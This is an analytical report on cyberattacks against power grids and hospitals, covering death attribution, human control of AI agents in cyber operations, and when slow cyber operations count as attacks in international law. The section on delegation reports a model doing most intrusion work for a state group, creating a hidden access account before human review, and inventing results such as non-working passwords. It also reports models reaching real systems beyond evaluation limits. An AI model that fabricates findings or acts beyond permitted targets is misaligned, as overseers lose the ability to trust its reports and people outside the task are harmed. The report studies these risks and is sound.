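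*Police probe lethal cyberattack on hospital* (DW, 2020) reported that German prosecutors had opened a "negligent homicide" investigation into a patient's death after a cyberattack on a hospital. After two months, they concluded that the woman was so ill she would probably have died anyway. They had a named patient, a known delay and full medical records, but still couldn't establish that the attack had killed her.

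In June 2024, ransomware hit Synnovis, a company that runs laboratories for the NHS. Two hospital trusts postponed 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures, according to Digital Health News' *Patient death linked to cyber attack on NHS pathology provider*. A year later, BBC's *Ransomware attack contributed to patient's death* (2025) reported that one patient had died unexpectedly during the attack. King's College Hospital's trust in London named several contributing factors, including a long wait for a blood test result, but did not say that a faster result would have saved the patient. The Health Service Journal counted nearly 600 incidents linked to the attack, and patient care suffered in 170 of them.

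The Düsseldorf prosecutors needed proof that the delay caused the death to bring a homicide case, whereas the London trust's patient safety review looked for anything that made a death more likely. The same death could therefore be attributed to a cyberattack in one country but not in another.

Sometimes a patient dies months after an attack. A baby born in an Alabama hospital during a ransomware attack in July 2019 suffered severe brain damage and died nine months later. The mother sued the hospital, alleging that it had failed to provide adequate care while its systems were down. The hospital denied responsibility and settled out of court (SecureWorld, 2024), so no court decided what had caused the death.

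### Measuring deaths in hospitals hit by ransomware

Researchers can compare large groups of patients to avoid having to prove that an attack harmed a particular person. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) links a list of ransomware attacks on American hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay sets out the design and covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

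The study concentrates on patients who were already in hospital when staff discovered the attack, because they could not have avoided it and the hospital could not have selected them in response to it. But patients who are still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who left in the previous five weeks, so their death rate would be higher even without an attack. The economists therefore measured the difference in death rates between these two groups at attacked hospitals, then subtracted the corresponding difference at comparison hospitals over the same period.

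The in-hospital death rate at attacked hospitals rose by 1.27 percentage points from a base of 3.74%, a 34% increase, relative to matched hospitals elsewhere in the same state. The rise was 1.40 points from a base of 3.64%, or 38%, relative to hospitals that criminals attacked at least five weeks later. Attacked hospitals also treated 17–24% fewer patients in the first week, and their patient numbers recovered within three weeks.

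The design is good, and the two comparison groups make the result more believable. The size of the effect is less certain. When Neprash and colleagues left out two large attacks that each affected many hospitals, the estimates fell slightly and became less precise. In the draft, which used a broader set of comparison hospitals, the main estimate was only 0.77 points. The draft also showed no rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of the patients who died in hospital might have died within weeks without the attack.

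In a hospital with 300 Medicare patients when an attack begins, about 11 would normally die, and the study's estimate implies that the attack would raise this to about 15. If the estimate is right, the four additional deaths are real, but they are statistical deaths because nobody could say which four patients would otherwise have lived. A doctor reviewing the 15 records might find a plausible medical explanation for every death.

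An earlier version of the study estimated that ransomware killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients nationwide in six years, according to *Study ties hospital ransomware to 38% mortality increase*, a post by the email security company Paubox. The estimate excludes younger patients and anyone covered by a private Medicare plan.

Harm may also spread to nearby hospitals that were not attacked. Neprash and colleagues found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals on average. But the review by Straw and colleagues includes a study of hospitals near an attacked one, where the share of cardiac arrest patients who survived in good condition fell from 40% to 4.5%, though 4.5% could be as few as one patient in 22. Both findings could be true, since an average over all patients can hide severe harm to the few who need urgent treatment.

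### Measuring deaths in blackouts

The most cited study of blackout deaths, by the epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell, examined the New York blackout of August 2003. They compared the number of deaths with an estimate of how many people would have died without the blackout. The difference was about 90 deaths, an increase of 28%, according to *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a later review. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from other causes rose by 25%. People aged 65 to 74 were the worst affected. Anderson and Bell suggested several reasons, including the physical strain of life without lifts or subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

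*Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, a study of Florida nursing homes, reports that Anderson and Bell found a raised risk of death for the rest of the month. The Florida study also found that, after Hurricane Irma in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25% more likely to die within seven days of landfall and about 10% more likely within 30 days. Homes that lose power in a hurricane may also suffer more from the storm in other ways, so the outages may not account for all of that difference.

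The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 is a cleaner case, because the weather was mild and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at once, for about ten hours. Konstantinoudis and Riou trained a statistical model on deaths from 2010 to 2024 and used it to predict how many people would have died without the blackout. Their estimates of excess deaths depend heavily on the period:

| Period | Spain (95% interval) | Portugal (95% interval) |
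|---|---|---|
| Day of the blackout | +14 (−59 to +80) | −32 (−71 to +4) |
| First three days | +167 (+28 to +300) | +6 (−65 to +73) |
| First seven days | +72 (−202 to +319) | −19 (−154 to +94) |

The Spanish total for the first three days is a 2.4% increase, and far higher than the seven deaths that Spain officially attributed to the blackout. Most of the extra deaths were among women aged 85 and over. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used a different model and estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, but the interval runs from −35 to 330, so the estimate is consistent with no extra deaths.

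The excess fades when deaths are counted over a full week, for at least two possible reasons. The extra days may add enough random variation to hide a real effect. Or the blackout may have killed very frail people who would otherwise have died a few days later, so that unusually few people died afterwards. The difference matters morally and legally, but the data can't show which explanation is right. It is also unclear whether people died a day or two after the blackout, or died that day and were recorded late.

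Portugal lost power at the same time but had no clear increase in deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou mention differences in how long the outage lasted and in how the two countries organise care for old people, but they could not test either explanation. Results from Tokyo also conflict. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite an 11% rise in deaths in the three days after a blackout during a 2019 typhoon, whereas *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* found that an outage in the Tokyo area had little effect on mortality, and stresses that the season and cause of an outage matter. A death rate measured in one blackout is therefore a poor basis for predicting deaths in another.

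### Applying these numbers to a military operation

Neither ransomware nor an accidental blackout is a good model of the substation example. Criminals usually want money, and the ones in Düsseldorf gave up the decryption key when they learned they had hit a hospital. State A wants the power to stay off for as long as the command post matters. An accidental nationwide blackout leaves hospitals with nowhere to send patients, while losing a single substation might not affect the hospital in the next town. But in a war that hospital may already be full of wounded, and fuel for generators may be scarce.

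The closest real counterpart may be the power cut in Caracas on 3 January 2026, when American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump attributed the outage to "a certain expertise", and former officials told Axios that it looked like a military cyber operation (*Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout*, 2026). American officials later told the New York Times that cyberattacks had cut the power and disabled air defence radars, according to SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack's Role in Maduro Capture Blackout*. *Cyberattack in Venezuela demonstrated precision of U.S. capabilities* (Barnes and Kurmanaev, 2026) adds that the operation also allowed the power to be restored. If so, the operators had some control over how long people went without power, which matters when the danger grows with every hour.

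But deaths in Caracas would be very hard to attribute to a cyber operation, because the grid was already exceptionally fragile and bombs fell on the same night. In *After Maduro's Capture, Venezuelans Now Live in Fear and Uncertainty*, a woman living near the Fuerte Tiuna military base told New Lines Magazine that her electricity went out after the first explosion. Her account is equally consistent with bomb damage and a cyberattack.

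The civilian studies can still give a rough idea of scale. Suppose that about 1% of the 500,000 people who depend on the substation die in a normal year, or nearly 14 a day. If deaths rose by 2.4% for four days, as they did for three days in Spain, about one extra person would die. With New York's 28% rise, about 15 would. The estimates differ by more than a factor of ten, and both leave out any deaths after power returns. They are also of little use for the 40 patients on ventilators, whose survival depends on whether the hospital's generator starts and how much fuel it has.

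## What does a person still decide when an AI agent runs the operation?

Someone in State A would have to find out how much fuel the hospital keeps for its generator. When an AI agent runs an operation, people have fewer occasions to do so. In the campaigns that companies and governments have described since 2025, people chose the victim and used the result, but handed much of the work in between to AI.

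### What attackers have delegated

The most detailed account is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the model against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a handful of them. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

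Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. The operators still made four decisions. They picked the targets, approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, approved the use of stolen passwords to get further inside, and decided which data to take. Claude worked out which systems mattered, which weaknesses to try, which accounts had the widest access and which stolen records were valuable.

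In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, Claude worked in a database for two to six hours, and the review took five to twenty minutes. Before that second review, Claude had already created a hidden account for getting back in, without any person checking that step first. In the substation example, creating the account would fall at the fourth control point, placing the code.

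The approvals also meant less than they might seem to, because Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, such as when it claimed to have passwords that didn't work. A spy who acts on an invented password loses some time, but an officer could kill people by approving an outage after an agent wrongly reports that the substation serves only the command post. The officer may not catch the mistake in ten minutes.

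Before these campaigns came to light, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) forecast that fully automated advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Chinese campaign fits that forecast fairly well, but the reports from autumn 2026 fit it less well. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 24 November the NCSC described "a marked rise" since September in attacks using AI agent frameworks that developers had built for security testing, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. An analyst at the security firm CrowdStrike told the same reporter that dozens of groups increasingly delegate decisions to AI agents. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the intruder named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without saying where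 to look or how. The agent found and used a weakness within 90 minutes.

On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) reports that the FBI had already issued an advisory about ARTEX, an automated hacking tool that attackers have used since August against energy and healthcare organisations, among others. The agents exploit newly discovered credentials by themselves, according to Faisal's *FBI Warns AI Agents Are Automating Attacks on US Government* (2026), whereas a person had to approve that step in the 2025 campaign. The attackers are different, so this isn't a clean comparison over time, but it suggests that this decision, one of the four, can be automated too. People still direct the tools, as Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers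 use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026) notes.

*FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the FBI recommends automatic containment for defenders but wants a person to approve payments. This division is sensible because a machine disconnected by mistake can be reconnected, while money sent to a criminal is hard to recover. By the same logic, a person should also have to approve a power cut that would affect a hospital.

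None of these reports describes an agent that damaged industrial equipment. The current frameworks also make so much noise that they are easy to detect, although the NCSC expects this may change if developers prioritize stealth (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An agent that noisy would be a poor choice for State A, whose code has to stay hidden from April to June.

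### What evaluators have tested

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what AI models can do on their own in simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in spring 2026, no model had completed that range, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By 13 May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos had completed it in about 3 of 10 attempts, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks*.

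Models have since improved a great deal on ordinary company networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke through the institute's hardest cyber range without human help. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards but had not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol, released a few months earlier, never did. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per success was $168, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*.

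Zero Energy has no defenders who respond, and a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI intended. AISI also said the results do not show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. State A needs all three abilities. So the tests are good evidence that an agent could manage the third control point, gaining access, but much weaker evidence about the two months that follow.

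People also set the boundaries of such tests, but AI systems have not always stayed within them. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that its AI research system had acted against real people over the internet (CyberScoop, *AISI, OpenAI report more 'unsanctioned' model hacks*). AISI reported that the exercise involved seven models and 122 runs. Models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reached real systems during security evaluations that summer (Martin 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). If State A gives its agent a list of permitted machines, it should enforce the list by some means other than the agent's own compliance.

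### How much a person settles at launch

A person makes decisions both by approving steps during the operation and by giving the instruction that starts it, which may be precise or very loose. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) uses the term "goal-specification granularity" for the share of the operative decision-making that a person fixes when configuring and launching the system, as opposed to what the system works out afterwards. Anyone who has the instruction can assess this share without knowing what the agent did, and the same agent can run at any level of granularity.

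Their own examples concern fuel supplies at a military installation. Here are the five levels applied to the substation example:

| Level | What the person fixes | What State A might tell the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fully specified | Target, method and steps | Use this code on these breakers at this hour in June |
| 2. Method-specified | Target and general type of method | Use this type of method on this control computer |
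| 3. Target-specified | Target | Disable this control computer |
| 4. Scope-specified | An area or class of targets | Cut the power at this substation |
| 5. Goal-specified | An objective | Make the command post lose power |

The March authorisation, as the example states it, is at or near Level 5. It names one military site, but the computers that control the site's electricity are somewhere else, so an agent with only this instruction would have to find and choose the substation itself. If State A's staff had traced the power lines and named the substation, the operation would move to Level 4, or to Level 3 if they also named the computer. The attack in Argentina was probably at Level 4, since the intruder named an organisation and left everything inside it to the agent.

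People make more of the decisions at levels closer to Level 1, but that doesn't solve the problem of delay. A Level 1 instruction that fixes the hour in June would still fail Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, while a Level 5 instruction could do better if it told the agent to call off the outage once the command post had moved. The levels also cover only what a person decides about the operation, and leave out how much the person knows about its consequences.

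### Why the law accepts a mine but struggles with an agent

Saito and colleagues devised the levels to deal with a problem about civilians who fight. International humanitarian law protects civilians from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act of direct participation must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause that harm directly, and must support one side against another.

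An act can meet the third condition, direct causation, by bringing about the harm in one causal step or by being an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation that directly causes the harm. Under the guidance, the second route covers a drone team in which only one person fires. Merely building up an army's capacity does not meet the condition, even if the harm could not have happened without it. Planting and detonating a roadside bomb is therefore direct participation, but smuggling its parts is not.

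Under this test, the guidance accepts mines, booby traps, timed devices and computer network attacks as direct causes of harm, however long the delay. Saito and colleagues reason that the person who lays a mine has already decided what it will do, and the mine only carries out that decision. On this reading, a civilian who wrote the substation code, picked the breakers and set the date would have directly caused the outage, even though it came two months later.

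They then work through three scenarios:

- A volunteer in the IT Army of Ukraine, an online force that attacks Russian websites, drafts an attack program with a language model, edits it and launches it by hand. The AI has only helped to write the code, so the harm is one step from the volunteer's act.
- An activist runs an agent that proposes each step of an intrusion, and approves every step before the agent takes it. The agent may suggest things the activist would never have thought of, but the decisions are still the activist's.
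- An activist tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses at a Russian military logistics provider, starts them and walks away. Hours or days later, the provider's systems go down.

The last scenario fails both versions of the direct causation test. The agents decided which weaknesses to use, when to act and how to get round the defences, so the harm is many steps from the launch. The activist also isn't part of a larger operation as the guidance uses the term, because no one else takes part and the operation's content did not exist when the activist acted. By default, the activist falls into the same category as a worker in a weapons factory and keeps a civilian's protection from attack. Saito and colleagues think this defeats the purpose of the rule, since the activist deliberately sent a system to harm a military target. The time limit on the loss of protection can't be applied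 either, because the activist does nothing after the launch that could mark its beginning and end.

One could reply that a computer worm also spreads through networks after a person releases it, and the law still treats the release as the cause. Saito and colleagues answer that the worm follows logic that a person encoded, whereas the agents generate their decisions from information they collect. That difference is real, but it's less clear that it should decide whether the release counts as the cause. Somebody who releases a worm that others wrote has encoded none of its logic and may barely understand it. The cases seem to differ in how well a person could foresee the result, which is a matter of degree.

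The scale is unclear at the same point, between Levels 4 and 5. Saito and colleagues put the logistics scenario at Level 5, where classification breaks down, and consider Level 4 contested but manageable. But the activist named a particular organisation, much as in their own example of Level 4. The substation operation falls on the same border, so two lawyers could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the launch directly caused the outage.

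This would not affect whether State B may attack State A's officers, because they are combatants, but it would matter if a civilian contractor launched the agent. The argument also helps explain when a delayed result is still a person's own decision. If an officer read the code in April, understood which breakers it would open and approved it, the operation would resemble the scenario with step-by-step approval, followed by a mine. However, Saito and colleagues warn that approval protects less as systems get better at generating and framing the options they present. Anthropic's account of ten-minute reviews and invented findings suggests the same.

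They also found that the main technical tools for governing AI, such as capability tests, watermarks and access controls, do not record what a person decided at launch. They propose that cloud platforms log a level for each deployment, but concede that this would miss activists who run agents on their own computers and anyone who disguises a loose goal as a chain of narrow requests. The Chinese operators' small, harmless-looking tasks were roughly that kind of disguise. A military would have less difficulty because it controls its own systems and could keep the original instruction and every approval.

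### An attempt to score control

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026) score meaningful human control from 0 to 1 in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*. They rate a system on five dimensions, multiply each rating by a weight and add the results. The table gives the weights, along with the ratings for NotPetya, the Russian data-destroying program of 2017, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years.

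| Dimension | Weight | What earns a 1 | Volt Typhoon | NotPetya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand | 0.25 | The state has studied how the system behaves in all the conditions of its use | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible | 0.70 | 0.20 |
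| Audit | 0.10 | An outside body can review a log of every action | 0.70 | 0.35 |

For Volt Typhoon, the sum is (0.25 × 0.70) + (0.25 × 0.65) + (0.30 × 0.61) + (0.10 × 0.70) + (0.10 × 0.70) = 0.66. The same calculation gives 0.23 for NotPetya.

To find a pass mark, Nayak and colleagues imagine a system that only just complies with humanitarian law. They set its Override rating at 1 − 1/R, where R is the lowest acceptable ratio of military advantage to civilian harm. They set the other four ratings at π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target really is civilian. The threshold is that system's total score:

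Threshold = 0.70 × π + 0.30 × (1 − 1/R)

With R at 15, the second term is 0.28. If the target is 85% likely to be civilian, the first term is 0.595 and the threshold is 0.875. If the target is wholly civilian, the threshold rises to 0.98.

All eleven state operations they scored fall between 0.19 and 0.66, well below either threshold. The 2016 attack on Kyiv's grid, which had a preset trigger time, is the most similar to the substation example and scores 0.28. The result doesn't depend on the weights, because every operation scores lower than the imagined system on every dimension.

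The finding by Nayak and colleagues depends on ratings that they call illustrative. They worked from public reports and gave the lower rating wherever a report was silent about a dimension. This favors their finding, contrary to what they say, because low ratings make it easier to conclude that an operation lacked control. States keep their abort procedures secret, so the score partly measures secrecy. The choice of cases is also debatable. They excluded the 2015 attack on Ukraine's grid because people directed it, but they included Volt Typhoon. That operation is known for patient intrusion, and it is doubtful whether it involved software that chose its own targets.

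To show that a system could pass, Nayak and colleagues invented an AI that defends a state's networks, with a public legal review, logged actions and a kill switch. They scored it at 0.91, above the 0.875 threshold but below the 0.98 one. They then had three instances of a language model rate all twelve cases without seeing the original scores. The instances agreed closely, though copies of a model probably share biases. They scored the invented system at 0.80 to 0.82, below both thresholds, and no real operation above 0.37. Nayak and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether any usable system would pass.

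A more basic problem with the threshold is that the rule of proportionality contains no ratio, and no court has adopted 15 as one. Even if a court had, it is hard to see why a ratio of advantage to harm should determine how easily an operator can abort, since aborting falls under a different duty, the duty to take precautions. The use of π is just as odd, because an attacker who thinks a target is 85% likely to be civilian should not attack it, however good the controls are.

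At the other extreme, if the target is certainly military, π is zero and the threshold drops to 0.28. The imagined system then needs no understanding, prediction, time or audit. State A could claim this threshold by naming the command post as its target. A stricter one would apply only if it named the substation, even though the power cut would be the same.

The weight on Time is particularly unhelpful for slow operations. If the substation code waits from April to June before doing anything irreversible, State A has two months to change its mind and gets the full Time rating, which adds 0.10 to the score. It would get the same rating with only a few hours. If the code opened the breakers the instant it arrived, State A would lose only 0.10. But State A needs both an abort command and time to send it, so adding the two as if they were independent makes little sense. Nayak and colleagues calculate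 that a system with an Override rating of 0.60 and full ratings on the other dimensions scores 0.88, which passes the 0.875 threshold. They therefore say that a system must also meet the standard on each dimension separately.

That extra check would catch code that nobody can reach, but not ignorance of the hospital, because Understand concerns the system's behaviour and Predict concerns the list of targets. If State A studied its agent thoroughly, named the substation, kept a working abort channel and let outsiders inspect the logs, it would score a perfect 1.00 even if nobody had asked what else the substation supplied.

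## When does a slow cyber operation count as an attack, and when does the attack begin?

International humanitarian law would require State A to find out what else the substation supplies mostly if cutting the power is an attack. The duties to verify a target, to weigh civilian harm against military advantage and to call off an unlawful operation all apply to attacks. If the outage isn't an attack, those duties don't apply, and neither does any rule on human control that is limited to attacks. Article 36 asked for control over "individual attacks", and the ban in the UN's December draft concerns effects "in attack".

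Some rules also apply to operations that don't count as attacks. Commanders must take constant care to spare civilians in every military operation. According to the ICRC's *International humanitarian law and cyber operations during armed conflicts* (2019), medical services and objects that a population needs to survive are also specially protected against all kinds of harmful operations. But none of these rules requires State A to weigh the expected deaths against the value of silencing a command post.

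Lawyers even disagree about whether State A could aim at a purely civilian target. Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires the parties to direct their "operations" only against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic's *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (UNIDIR, 2026) therefore extends the rule of distinction to all military operations, although one of its worked examples exempts an operation that falls short of an attack. The best-known expert study, the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), interprets the rule more narrowly, as prohibiting operations against civilians only if they amount to attacks. On that view, State A could black out a town with no command post in it, provided the blackout was not an attack and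 broke no other rule.

### Violence judged by its results

Under Article 49 of Additional Protocol I, an operation is an attack if it involves "acts of violence" against the enemy. Lawyers judge violence by its consequences, so they agree that using poison gas is an attack even though the gas usually harms its victims without any physical impact. By the same reasoning, opening a circuit breaker by remote command can be an attack if its consequences are violent.

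The Tallinn experts applied the same reasoning to computers. They define a cyber operation as an attack, whether offensive or defensive, if it is "reasonably expected" to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. The definition first appeared as Rule 30 of the 2013 manual and is now Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), neither of which is binding on states.

The harm doesn't have to occur in the hacked system. If an intruder opens a dam's gates and floods the valley below, the experts see no reason to treat the flood differently from one caused by bombing, even if the computer is unharmed. An operation also counts as an attack if the only foreseeable harm is to bystanders, and serious illness can count as injury. The victim doesn't have to recognise what happened. This matters for slow operations, since doctors in State B may never connect a death in July with code that an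 agent left in April.

So deaths at the hospital could make the outage an attack even if the code broke nothing in the substation. The ICRC's 2019 paper gives almost the same example, in which intensive-care patients die because a cyber operation on an electricity network cuts off their hospital's power. CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, a collection of national positions, lists Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland and the United States among the states that count foreseeable indirect harm when deciding whether an operation is an attack.

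Israel also counts indirect harm when deciding whether a cyber operation is an attack, such as an aircraft crash expected to result from shutting off electricity at a military airfield. The expected harm must have some likelihood and "adequate causal proximity" to the act. An aircraft may crash within minutes of losing guidance, whereas a hospital patient on a ventilator is in danger after a power cut only if the generator fails or runs out of fuel. Israel's statement doesn't specify how many such steps would make the harm too remote.

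The law is circular here because the detailed duty to find out about civilian harm applies only to attacks, but whether an operation is an attack depends on how much harm its planners expect. An officer in State A who has never looked into the hospital may expect no deaths, conclude that the operation is not an attack, and see no reason to look. The word "reasonably" in the definition limits this problem, because an officer shouldn't benefit from ignorance that a sensible colleague would have corrected. The duty of constant care arguably also requires some inquiry. Still, CCDCOE notes that lawyers have said little about how foreseeable the harm must be.

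The rough estimate of one to 15 extra deaths in four days for a town of 500,000 suggests that causing a long blackout there would usually count as an attack, assuming lawyers accept statistically predicted deaths that can't be tied to particular patients. Either way, somebody has to gather facts about the town before anyone can say which rules apply, so human judgement is needed earlier than the law on attacks strictly requires.

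### Disabling something without breaking it

Suppose State A has checked that the hospital's generator has fuel for two weeks. Its planners expect no deaths or injuries, and the code only opens breakers. Whether the outage is an attack then depends on whether loss of function counts as damage.

The ICRC considers an operation designed to disable a computer or network an attack, whether it uses a bomb or code. It argues that a belligerent could otherwise knock out civilian electricity, banking or communications without following essential rules that protect civilians, which would defeat the purpose of those rules. The wording of Additional Protocol I gives this reading some support, because its definition of a military objective mentions an object's "neutralization" alongside its destruction and capture. This suggests that the drafters were not thinking only of physical damage.

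Israel answers that the law has always required physical damage for an "attack". States have never treated jamming, economic sanctions or the seizure of property as attacks in themselves, and in Israel's view they have made no special rule for computers. This is a serious argument, because a definition that covered every loss of function might also cover ordinary radio jamming. France accepts a broad definition but limits this problem by excluding operations such as flooding a propaganda website with traffic.

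Calling a cyber operation an attack doesn't forbid it, though a government might also worry that doing so would discourage a less harmful way to fight. Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, who worked on these questions at the ICRC, accept in *Twenty years on* (2020) that a cyber operation can sometimes achieve a military objective with less incidental damage than other weapons. If the operation counts as an attack, planners must check the target and weigh the harm, but the duty to take precautions already favours the method that endangers civilians least.

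The Tallinn Manual experts could not agree on whether interfering with an object's function counts as damage. Some held that it never does. Most thought it does if restoring the object requires replacing physical components, but they disagreed about whether having to reinstall an operating system is enough. A few would have counted any loss of use, whatever the cause. The majority also concluded that blocking email across a country, without damaging the systems that carry it, is not an attack under present law. A minority expected that other states would call it one if it happened in a war.

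Here is how the main readings apply to the substation if State A expects no injury and no physical harm elsewhere:

| Reading | Who has taken it | Is the outage an attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Only physical damage counts | Israel, Denmark, some Tallinn experts | No, if the code only opens breakers |
| Loss of function counts if someone must replace parts | Most Tallinn experts | Only if the code ruins equipment that crews must replace |
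| Loss of function counts if the adversary must act to restore it | France | Yes, if crews must reset breakers or reinstall software |
| Disabling the system is enough | ICRC, Costa Rica | Yes |

Under the Tallinn majority's reading, two cyber operations could each cut a town's power for four days, yet only one would be an attack. An operation that required replacing a controller would qualify, but one that only required crews to visit dozens of sites would not.

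### Which states take which side

Most states have not taken a public position on when a cyber operation counts as an attack. Biggio and Kastelic found 24 states that mention the notion of attack in their national positions on cyber operations. They class six as restrictive, meaning that these states require physical harm, and 12 as expansive. The other six mention the term without developing it or say that it needs more study.

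The six states classed as restrictive are Australia, Britain, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Israel and New Zealand, but only Israel and Denmark clearly belong in that group. Britain's test is whether an operation has "the same or similar effects" as physical action that would be an attack. That could include causing a blackout, since bombing a substation also causes one. New Zealand counts loss of function if it is "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean a permanent loss, whereas CCDCOE lists New Zealand among the states that don't require physical damage.

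The expansive group includes Austria, Costa Rica, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan and Pakistan. Slovenia and Colombia, which published their positions in 2025, are among its newer members. The group's members differ on what counts. Costa Rica would count ransomware even though its effects are reversible. Italy, in a passage CCDCOE quotes, counts "disruption in the functioning of critical infrastructure" that is more than minimal, which would presumably cover the substation. Pakistan focuses on operations against critical civilian infrastructure.

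The United States has not committed to either reading. In 2016 it told states to consider, among other things, the nature and scope of the effects and whether they are kinetic or non-kinetic. So the broad reading has more declared supporters, but some militarily important states reject it or have not taken a position. American and French planners might therefore disagree about whether the same blackout counts as an attack.

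According to the Tallinn Manual, the law on attacks applies fully to a cyber operation that is an integral part of a larger attack, just as it applies to using a laser to guide a bomb. If State A cut the power to its enemy's air-defence post so that its aircraft could get through to bomb a target, the outage would be part of an attack on any of these readings. This may be the most likely reason to black out such a post.

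Whether an operation is an attack also depends on its expected effects, which are harder to determine when an AI agent picks the method. In one of Biggio and Kastelic's scenarios, malware that wipes the control system of a power grid is expected to start fires in two data centres. In the other, the same type of malware is expected only to delete data. Everyone would count the first operation as an attack, but only states that read the law broadly would count the second. If an officer orders the agent only to cut power to the command post, the agent might open the breakers or destroy a transformer. An officer who wants to rely on the narrow reading would have to prohibit destructive methods in the order and check that the agent can't use them.

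### Mines, timers and code that waits

If the outage is an attack, it could begin when the code is placed in April, when it is triggered in June or when the first patient dies, although the last makes little sense. The Tallinn experts agreed that an attack stopped by a firewall is still an attack, so no one has to be hurt for an attack to begin. And if an attack began only with the first death, the duty to cancel it would come too late to save that patient.

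Governments negotiating Additional Protocol I in the 1970s faced a similar question about whether laying a landmine was an attack. The ICRC's later commentary records a "general feeling" among the negotiators that there is an attack whenever a mine directly endangers somebody. The Tallinn experts reasoned by analogy that placing malware with a time delay, or malware that responds to a particular event, is an attack if the intended harm is serious enough, even if the malware never activates. Some of them held instead that the attack occurs only once the malware activates.

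The comparison with mines is a little less helpful than it seems. A mine might directly endanger somebody as soon as a soldier buries it, or only when a person comes near it, and the negotiators' phrase fits both readings. The patients who will be on ventilators in June are not in obvious danger from the code in April, when many of them aren't in hospital yet.

Later mine law is clearer, because a 1996 protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons applies several targeting rules to the placing of the weapon. It forbids soldiers to place a mine where they can expect it to cause excessive civilian harm, and it requires advance warning of mines that may affect civilians, unless circumstances don't permit. These rules also cover booby traps and "other devices", which include hand-placed munitions set off by remote control or after a delay. The protocol was written for munitions,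 so it doesn't govern code in a substation. But it shows that states have been willing to require legal judgments before a weapon is left in place.

The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) relies on this protocol to conclude that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins at activation, which it defines as the point after which the system can select and engage targets without further human action. The ICRC's main reason is that people have to make the legal assessments, and after activation they no longer choose the target or the time. It acknowledges that views differ.

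Under this test, the start of the substation attack depends on how the code is triggered. If the code is set to run in June, State A's people have done everything necessary by April, and the attack begins then. If the code waits for a command, it can't cut the power until somebody sends one, so the attack begins in June. The April work would then resemble fixing explosives to a bridge and leaving the detonator switched off. The Tallinn commentary on malware fits this distinction reasonably well, since it mentions time delays and triggering events but not code that needs a further command.

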